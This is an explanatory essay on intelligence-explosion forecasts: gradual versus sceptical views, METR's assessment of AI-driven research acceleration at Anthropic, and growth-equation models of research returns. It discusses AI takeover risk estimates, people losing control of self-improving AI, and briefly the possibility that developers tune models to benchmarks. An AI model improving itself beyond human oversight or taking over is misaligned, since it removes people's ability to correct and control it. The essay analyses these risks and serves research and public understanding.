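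Erdil now takes the second possibility more seriously. In April 2025, he and Besiroglu expected transformative AI in 2045 or later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in November 2026, Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, his opponent in the debate, puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

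### The gradual view in five steps

| Step | What the gradual view needs | Compared with the software-only view |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | AI takes over a growing share of research and other work | Less: people can keep doing part of the research |
| Returns | Research, new chips and investment together outpace rising difficulty | Less: software does not have to sustain the loop alone |
| Compute | The supply of chips and electricity keeps growing | Less from a fixed stock of chips, but more from factories and power stations |
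| Power | Companies and governments adopt AI as it improves | Less: AI is already in wide use before it becomes superhuman |
| Non-intervention | Nobody stops a process that may last years and is partly public | More: there is more time to notice and object |

In the returns step, a growing stock of chips can offset the rising difficulty of research. If each doubling of software efficiency takes three times as much research as the last, progress slows down with a fixed stock of chips, because the same chips can run only twice as many AI researchers after each doubling. If the stock of chips also grows by half over that time, the workforce triples and progress keeps its pace. The new chips also ease the shortage of computing power for experiments.

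The two views can both be right about different stages. AI might improve gradually through more chips and investment until it can do all AI research, and a software intelligence explosion might follow. So someone who expects a gradual start still has to say what happens after that point.

### Gradual does not mean late or safe

The word "slow" has caused much of the confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* points out that people used it to mean smooth, and argues that a smooth takeoff might well take less time than an abrupt one. A smooth takeoff gives governments some warning and lets researchers test safety methods on weaker systems first. But it also spreads AI among many companies and countries, so no single developer controls the outcome.

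AI takeover is also only one of the dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Even if AI did what its developers intended, societies would then have to deal in quick succession with dangers such as new weapons or a small group using AI to seize power.

Christiano himself now thinks the danger could be very close. He heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but spoke as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a November 2026 interview. He warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers raced ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of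 superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, as well as METR's finding about progress at Anthropic.

Events so far support only part of his 2018 argument. AI did become useful for AI research before it became superhuman at it, but it has not brought the economic growth he expected to come first. For output to double in the four years to the end of 2027, it would have had to grow about 19 percent a year, and actual growth has been far lower. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within the next year, the takeoff would be fast by his test. If factories took years to catch up, output might first double over four years, and the takeoff would count as slow despite the same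 leap in AI's abilities.

Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. Without better security, a company that slowed down for safety could lose its methods to a rival that then raced ahead. Hanson had counted leaks as a protection because they keep any one competitor from getting too far in front, but Christiano worries that they also make it dangerous for the leader to stop.

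## The case against any runaway acceleration

Supporters of the software-only and gradual views disagree about what will drive a takeoff, but both expect one. Sceptics doubt that runaway acceleration will ever happen, though most accept that AI is useful for AI research and will change the world a great deal. Their position has a logical advantage, because a takeoff requires every step to hold and they need to show only that one fails.

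### Good ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed academic case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing faster and faster until it was far beyond any person's. He calls this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. For example, a famous 1960 model of accelerating population growth projected an infinite world population in 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion.

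Thorstad's main objection is to the returns step. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs approved in America in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chip companies kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but doing so took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. He argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because the problems get harder regardless of who works on them.

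Supporters of an explosion already allow for rising difficulty, and ask only whether the research workforce would grow faster. Thorstad's chip example suggests it could. A doubling every two years for 43 years makes about 21 doublings, so an eighteenfold rise in difficulty means each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the research workforce, progress would have accelerated. The example counts against an explosion only if a system with twice the capacity does much less than twice the research.

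Thorstad argues against runaway acceleration, citing a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

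The chess result depends partly on how skill is measured. On the usual rating scale, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither measure shows how much better a system would be at AI research. More efficient software would also enlarge the AI workforce, but Thorstad's objection still applies, because the extra researchers must eventually produce much better AI to reach superintelligence. According to Noahpinion, the AI researcher François Chollet went further in March 2026 and conjectured that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, which would weaken the power step as well.

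Thorstad's most convincing point is that the older arguments offered little evidence. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A small difference in design ability, he said, separated someone who could design a computer from someone who could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Bostrom assumed that AI gets easier to improve as it gets better, on the grounds that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but the effort had grown enormously. These replies don't refute Eth and Davidson's later case, which starts from measured gains in software efficiency.

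### Weak links

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that when a result requires many tasks, the tasks that improve least limit overall progress. This weak-links argument bears on the automation and compute steps.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can speed up 90 days of the work but not the other 10.

| Speed-up on the tasks AI can do | Days on those tasks | Days on the rest | Overall speed-up |
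|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 times | 9 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times | 0.09 | 10 | 9.9 |

The last tenfold improvement saves less than a day. The same thing can happen in a whole economy. As the tasks that AI does well become cheap, the remaining tasks account for most of the cost and determine how fast output can grow. Thorstad applies the argument to self-improving AI. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and AI could not plausibly make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight.

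The argument shows that the speed-up has a limit, but the limit may be high. A tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of research into one. The limit would also rise as AI improved, from 10 times to 100 if AI learned to do nine of the ten remaining days' work. Researchers can also sometimes avoid a slow task. Thorstad calls it an "unalterable mathematical fact" that an algorithm runs no faster than its slowest component, but a researcher can replace the algorithm with one that doesn't need that component. The weak link most likely to remain after full automation is the supply of computing power for experiments.

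### A loop too weak to sustain itself

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, accepts that AI speeds up AI research but denies that this leads to an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he expects "incredibly rapid" progress by the standards of nearly any other technology. But he argues that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. By his calculation, the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He says that he could be wrong and that researchers need better data.

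Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes how the self-improvement loop might weaken even as AI becomes central to building AI. As a company adds AI agents and computing power, the agents repeat more of one another's work and waste more of their effort. The post also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

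Both accounts concern the returns step, and both could be true even if AI does nearly all the research. They depend on how much the losses grow as AI improves. Better AI might also be better at dividing up work and avoiding repetition.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor look mainly at what happens outside AI companies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" allows for enormous effects. But they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people staying in control of it.

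AI progress involves inventing new methods, turning them into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, by Cotra and Narayanan, discusses the example of self-driving cars. Developers must test the cars on real roads to find failures and learn from them, which takes time, and many people don't want to be test subjects.

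Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a similar idea. An agent tests hypotheses one at a time, and greater intelligence only helps it choose which to test. A perfect agent always picks a productive one. An ordinary agent does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. If a tenth of hypotheses are productive, the ordinary agent succeeds on 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19 percent of its tests, so the perfect agent is only about 5.3 times as fast. Its advantage never exceeds tenfold, however rare productive hypotheses are. But that limit follows directly from the one-tenth figure assumed for the ordinary agent. If the figure were one-hundredth, the limit would be a hundredfold. The model also leaves out the possibility that a more intelligent agent would design quicker or more informative tests.

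These arguments apply mostly to the power step. Luuk concedes that testing is a much weaker limit in purely digital work, and slow adoption could delay AI's effects on the economy while a software intelligence explosion happened inside one company. *ai is not normal technology* accepts that adoption will be slow but argues that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

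In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology view "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one that recursive self-improvement might bring. With that condition, the view is no longer an argument against an explosion, so he needs separate reasons to think that one won't happen. He gave some in September, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI had automated.

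In that post, Narayanan argues that people can hand tasks to AI without automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole research process, and automate that process without speeding up progress, let alone causing an explosion. His main precedent is software engineering, where many companies now have AI write almost all of their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over every task that people can specify clearly, leaving people with the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential. He also warns that if all researchers use similar AI models, their ideas may become more alike, so that the field as a whole learns less even though each researcher produces more.

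The software precedent is good evidence that automating coding is not enough for runaway acceleration. But Kokotajlo and Lifland already assumed this, and the explosion they describe also requires AI to take over research judgement. Narayanan expects some human work to remain even then, though he allows that AI agents may soon overcome their current weaknesses in creativity and judgement.

### What 2026 has changed

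Some sceptical claims are now out of date. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, wrote that AI progress had no inflection point and that current systems remained "narrow". Naam saw no signs of acceleration as late as September 2026. In November, METR estimated a doubling in speed at Anthropic, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which is evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

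Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and that it redacted the evidence METR found most useful. That makes it harder for outsiders to judge the size of the effect. But even the low end of METR's range means faster progress than before.

El Louadi also offered evidence of diminishing returns. Annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although spending on research had risen almost fivefold. This is weak evidence, because gains had to shrink as scores approached the maximum of 100 percent.

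The new evidence has changed some minds, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects it by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He still accepts part of the sceptics' case, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work.

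Other sceptical claims have survived. METR's estimate can't show whether progress will keep accelerating or settle at the new speed. Nobody has yet observed AI improving itself through many generations without people, and OpenAI wrote in September, in a passage Narayanan quotes, that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". The prediction of slow economic change has also held up so far. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions whether automating AI research would quickly lead to superintelligence in every field, since AI companies increasingly concentrate on coding and AI research.

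### The sceptics' future as a chain

A sceptic can be confident that there will be no runaway acceleration without being sure of any one objection. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance that people remain essential to AI research. If they don't, there is a 40 percent chance that rising difficulty outpaces progress. If it doesn't, there is a 30 percent chance that a shortage of chips stops the acceleration. The chance that none of these happens is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29 percent, so the chance of no runaway acceleration is about 71 percent.

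The future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is more specific, and it requires several things to be true together:

1. Some obstacle, such as work that only people can do or the rising difficulty of research, keeps automated research from running away.
2. The obstacle persists as AI improves.
3. New chips and investment don't produce the acceleration that software alone could not.
4. Organisations adopt AI slowly, even when much better systems are available and their rivals are using them.
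5. People remain in control of AI.

Technologik explicitly states a version of the second premise in *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, and suspects that many barriers are "more structurally resistant to being dissolved by better capabilities" than people assume. This premise is demanding for a forecast that covers decades, because an obstacle with a 90 percent chance of surviving each year has only a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 12 percent chance of lasting twenty. This calculation might apply to a skill that AI lacks today, though it would not apply to a physical limit.

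Naam's future requires less, because he expects AI itself to improve very quickly. The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay and is agnostic about an explosion, expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not one happens. So an argument against an explosion doesn't by itself show that superintelligence is far away.

People could also remain essential to AI research by choice. Narayanan calls the human bottleneck "a good thing" because it keeps people in control, and he thinks fully automated self-improvement is a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. If AI could do the research without people, and only a law or company policy kept them involved, that rule would be preventing an explosion, and the future sceptics expect would last only as long as the rule did.

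## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Narayanan argues that companies can automate many tasks without speeding up progress. This was hard to test while outsiders could see little of how AI companies work, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR examine many of its internal records. Those records, staff surveys and counts of computer code all provide evidence about the automation step, the first of the five.

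The labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work because of AI. The acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did before AI contributed much to research. The uplift has to be larger than the acceleration it produces, because progress also depends on computing power. If AI made a company's researchers four times as fast, the company's AI might improve only about one and a half times as fast.

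### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main evidence on acceleration. The fullest summary of its figures is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's evaluators, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

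METR found a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The finding covers only well-specified tasks with checkable results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR's team was not unanimous. The team worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

The evidence that outsiders can examine comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's progress on the index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

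This interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain, to 2.9. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make the comparison misleading. Which explanation is right matters because an acceleration of 1.4 requires much less help from AI than one of 1.9.

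Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz explains that with public models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument harder to defend. But Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which makes any later speed-up look larger.

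METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, that share means AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

One researcher interviewed said that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, and that with AI people now try far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI. METR's 80 percent figure is a subjective judgement, and it is much less certain than the finding that progress has sped up at all.

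### What the redactions do to the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

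Outsiders can therefore debate the index but not most of the reasons behind METR's overall conclusion. They have to take the 80 percent figure almost entirely on trust. Even full publication might not settle the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure about it.

One reason to trust METR's judgement is that it kept control of its methods and conclusions and publicly criticised the redactions. Another is that, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is less likely to reflect what they hoped to find. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

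There are also reasons for caution. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

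Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but by a factor of less than two. A private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

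A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The company crosses the threshold when capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. But if Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, doubling that pace would not reach twice the fastest earlier rate.

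### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress implies that AI has sped up researchers roughly tenfold. She assumes that the doubling is real and that AI caused most of it.

**From overall progress to software.** Like Davidson, Cotra measures AI capability by effective compute, which combines training compute with software quality. Researchers improve only the software. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all the extra progress. Write A for the overall acceleration and s for the share of earlier progress that came from software. Software progress must then speed up by a factor of

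1 + (A − 1) / s.

With A = 2, this gives 3 if software accounted for half of earlier progress and 2.5 if it accounted for two-thirds. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

**From software to labour.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so that

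software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5.

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs. If only labour changes, doubling software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. The uplift is therefore about 4 to 9 times.

Faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power made up for the rising difficulty. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift may now be a factor of about 10, though she calls the figure very uncertain.

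She compares the uplift to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. They would think, read and talk ten times as fast, not only code faster. This is a larger uplift than giving each researcher the output of a ten-person team, since ten people working together get less than ten times as much done as one. Anthropic probably could not have achieved it by hiring any number of people.

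The answer depends most on the size of the acceleration. The table shows the results of the first two steps for other values in METR's plausible range, assuming that software accounted for between half and two-thirds of earlier progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Speed-up in software progress | Labour uplift, before allowing for harder problems |
|---|---|---|
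| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

METR would not have been surprised by any of these accelerations, so the same method could yield an uplift of 2 or of 25. The assumption that labour and computing power matter equally has a smaller effect. Greenblatt has suggested giving labour a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5, which would reduce the uplift needed to triple software progress from 9 to about 7.

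Cotra also assumes that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also give its capabilities researchers a larger share of its chips. If Anthropic did that, its researchers would have needed less help from AI to make the same progress. The check that Anthropic dropped might have shown whether this happened.

### What researchers say about their own speed

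In October, Anthropic's staff said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster on average, which is close to Cotra's estimate. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But the figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji. According to Brinsa, METR treated it as very loose evidence.

Survey results depend as much on how the question is worded as on how many people answer. In an earlier survey, in March 2026, the median answer among Anthropic's staff was that AI had raised their output fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of that number, under which Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls an uplift of that size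 very unlikely for the AI that Anthropic had at the time.

In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an even earlier survey by the company. METR said that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk from the model in question was very low, but said that the survey was weak evidence for this.

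METR ran a larger and more detailed survey between February and April 2026. Its main innovation was to ask about speed and value separately. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median answer among 349 technical workers was that AI made them 3 times as fast. On three questions about how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR regards value as much closer than speed to what matters for AI progress.

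Anthropic asked its staff about speed in its October polls. If they overstated their gains in the same proportion as these workers did, their twelvefold speed-up would correspond to a roughly six- to eightfold rise in value. This adjustment is rough, because AI companies have better models and do different work.

Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they know how badly people have judged this before. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from random.

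The best-known example of such misjudgement is METR's trial from early 2025. METR randomly decided which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent, when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent.

This slowdown is poor evidence about current AI. The tools were much weaker, and Kwa, a METR researcher, attributes part of the misjudgement to developers' inexperience with them. He reports that METR has since found self-reported gains of around twofold, and that developers now want to use AI so much that METR could not run a randomised trial to measure the effect. Their reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps, but it doesn't show by how much. The 40-percentage-point gap in 2025 between the effect people felt and the actual effect remains relevant.

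### Eight times as much code

Counting code avoids relying on self-reports. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each added 8 times as much code per day to its software as they had between 2021 and 2024. In *When AI builds itself*, the company warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

In a note from mid-2026, Kwa worked out what the figure implies for researchers. Suppose that they used to spend half their time coding, and that AI does nothing for the other half. If code output rises by a factor M and coding has a share β of the work, the labour uplift is

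M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

This assumes that code is a moderately good substitute for other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Changing that assumption has little effect on the uplift. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift time away from coding. Code output can then have risen eightfold only if AI makes coding about 23 times as fast, which frees a great deal of time for other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, researchers will spend almost all their time coding. Making coding about 4.2 times as fast is then enough to explain the extra code, and the uplift is about 3.1.

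The quality of the code matters more. If AI speeds up routine code more than crucial code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Developers in METR's 2025 trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very rough. Correcting for that as well would lower the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, and some of it is barely useful. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree with it.

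An uplift of 2.5 is far below Cotra's 10. If we work backwards through her first two steps, it would make overall progress only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is near the bottom of METR's plausible range and close to its estimate with other developers' models included.

Part of the gap comes from timing. Code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026, and 8 times in the second. It had probably risen further by October. Kwa's estimate also leaves out any help with work other than coding, and a gain of only 1.3 times there would raise his first figure from 2.8 to 3.2.

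But these corrections are enough only if AI now helps a great deal with the rest of research. If code output had doubled again by October, to 16 times its old level, a tenfold uplift in Kwa's basic model would require the other half of researchers' work to have become about 6 times as productive. If that has happened, AI already contributes heavily to the planning and interpretation that sceptics expect people to keep doing. Otherwise, the acceleration is probably less than twofold, or more of it comes from sources other than AI.

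### Faster research is not yet automated research

Anthropic says its Claude models write a "large majority" of the code in its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

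The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the automation step. AI very probably speeds up research at Anthropic substantially, but researchers there still do essential work. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI trends, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining work as steadily as it took over the earlier work. METR's acceleration figure doesn't show whether this assumption holds, because a doubling could come either from AI that helps people with everything or from AI that does some tasks entirely and others not at all.

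In its May review, METR faulted Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that waited for full automation before becoming concerned could miss most of the acceleration. Whether each gain will make the next one come faster depends on the returns step.

### What would be better evidence

Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress are probably the most useful missing numbers. Cotra's derivation starts by inferring the speed of software progress from a benchmark index, and these estimates would replace that inference with a measurement. If Anthropic can't publish them without helping its rivals, it could show them to a second evaluator or to the government. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

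Similar assessments of other developers would help to explain why the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes their models. Evaluators will also need harder tests, because Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

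Companies could improve their surveys cheaply. METR recommends larger samples, questions about value instead of speed, and more answers from managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains better than individual staff. It also suggests surveying the same people repeatedly to compare the gains they expected with those they later report. Finally, METR proposes asking people how much compensation they would accept to lose AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them, so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully.

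Records of how researchers spend their time would narrow Kwa's estimate. If they now spend much less time coding than before, code is a poor substitute for their other work and has probably stopped being the main constraint. A company could also randomly assign some teams to use last year's models for a few months and compare their results with those of teams using the newest models. This would be expensive, but more people might agree to it than to working without AI.

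The best evidence for the automation step would be a record of research projects that AI had run from the choice of question to the final result. Evaluators could then compare how much AI-run and human-led projects improved the next model.

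## Whether each improvement makes the next one come faster

A company that fully automated its research with AI might still get only a single jump in research speed. Each improvement makes the next one come faster only if the AI workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. Economists have an equation for how these two effects combine, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion adapt it to AI.

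### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Ord sets out the version for AI. Write S for the efficiency of AI software and L for the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of S = k × L^λ × S^(−β)

where k is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) represents the crowding penalty. Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles their progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as fast.

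The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows a given workforce's rate of progress by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore always slows down.

The feedback loop appears once AI does all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same stock of chips, C, can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × S. Putting this into the equation gives

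growth rate of S = k × C^λ × S^(λ − β)

In a software intelligence explosion, C stays fixed, so the outcome depends on how λ compares with β. If λ is larger, the growth rate rises as S rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows. If the two are equal, efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate.

The returns parameter r is λ divided by β, so it is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. It is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles, so researchers can estimate r from history without knowing λ or β. If efficiency and research input have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

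Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent in his equation for the growth of S. His equation gives the absolute rate of increase rather than the percentage growth rate, so the exponent is higher by 1, making it 1 + λ − β. His exponent and the returns parameter both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values are not otherwise comparable.

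### A small difference in β

Suppose that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month. The table compares a β of 0.5 with a β of 0.8.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter, λ / β | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Ord's exponent, 1 + λ − β | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Output of the doubled workforce | 1.52 times | 1.52 times |
| Difficulty of the next doubling | 1.41 times | 1.74 times |
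| Time for the next doubling | 7% less | 15% more |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | Twice the original | A quarter of the original |
| Time for all ten doublings | 7.5 months | 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The company reaches that level in both cases, but by then its progress is speeding up in the first and slowing toward a stop in the second. Even in the first case the acceleration is mild at the start, since a thousandfold improvement only doubles the growth rate.

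The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also estimates r at 1.2. But it accounts for a fixed supply of chips for experiments, which halves the exponent on labour to 0.3, and it sets β at 0.25. With these values, efficiency has to double twenty times, rather than ten, for the growth rate to double.

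### Where the estimates of r come from

Davidson and Houlden start with computer vision, which has the best data. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. They then adjust this figure for the ways an explosion would differ.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also lets a company train more capable AI | 2.8 |
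| Fine-tuning, prompting and other work after the main training run bring further gains | 4 |
| The supply of chips for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, which offer easy discoveries of their own | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

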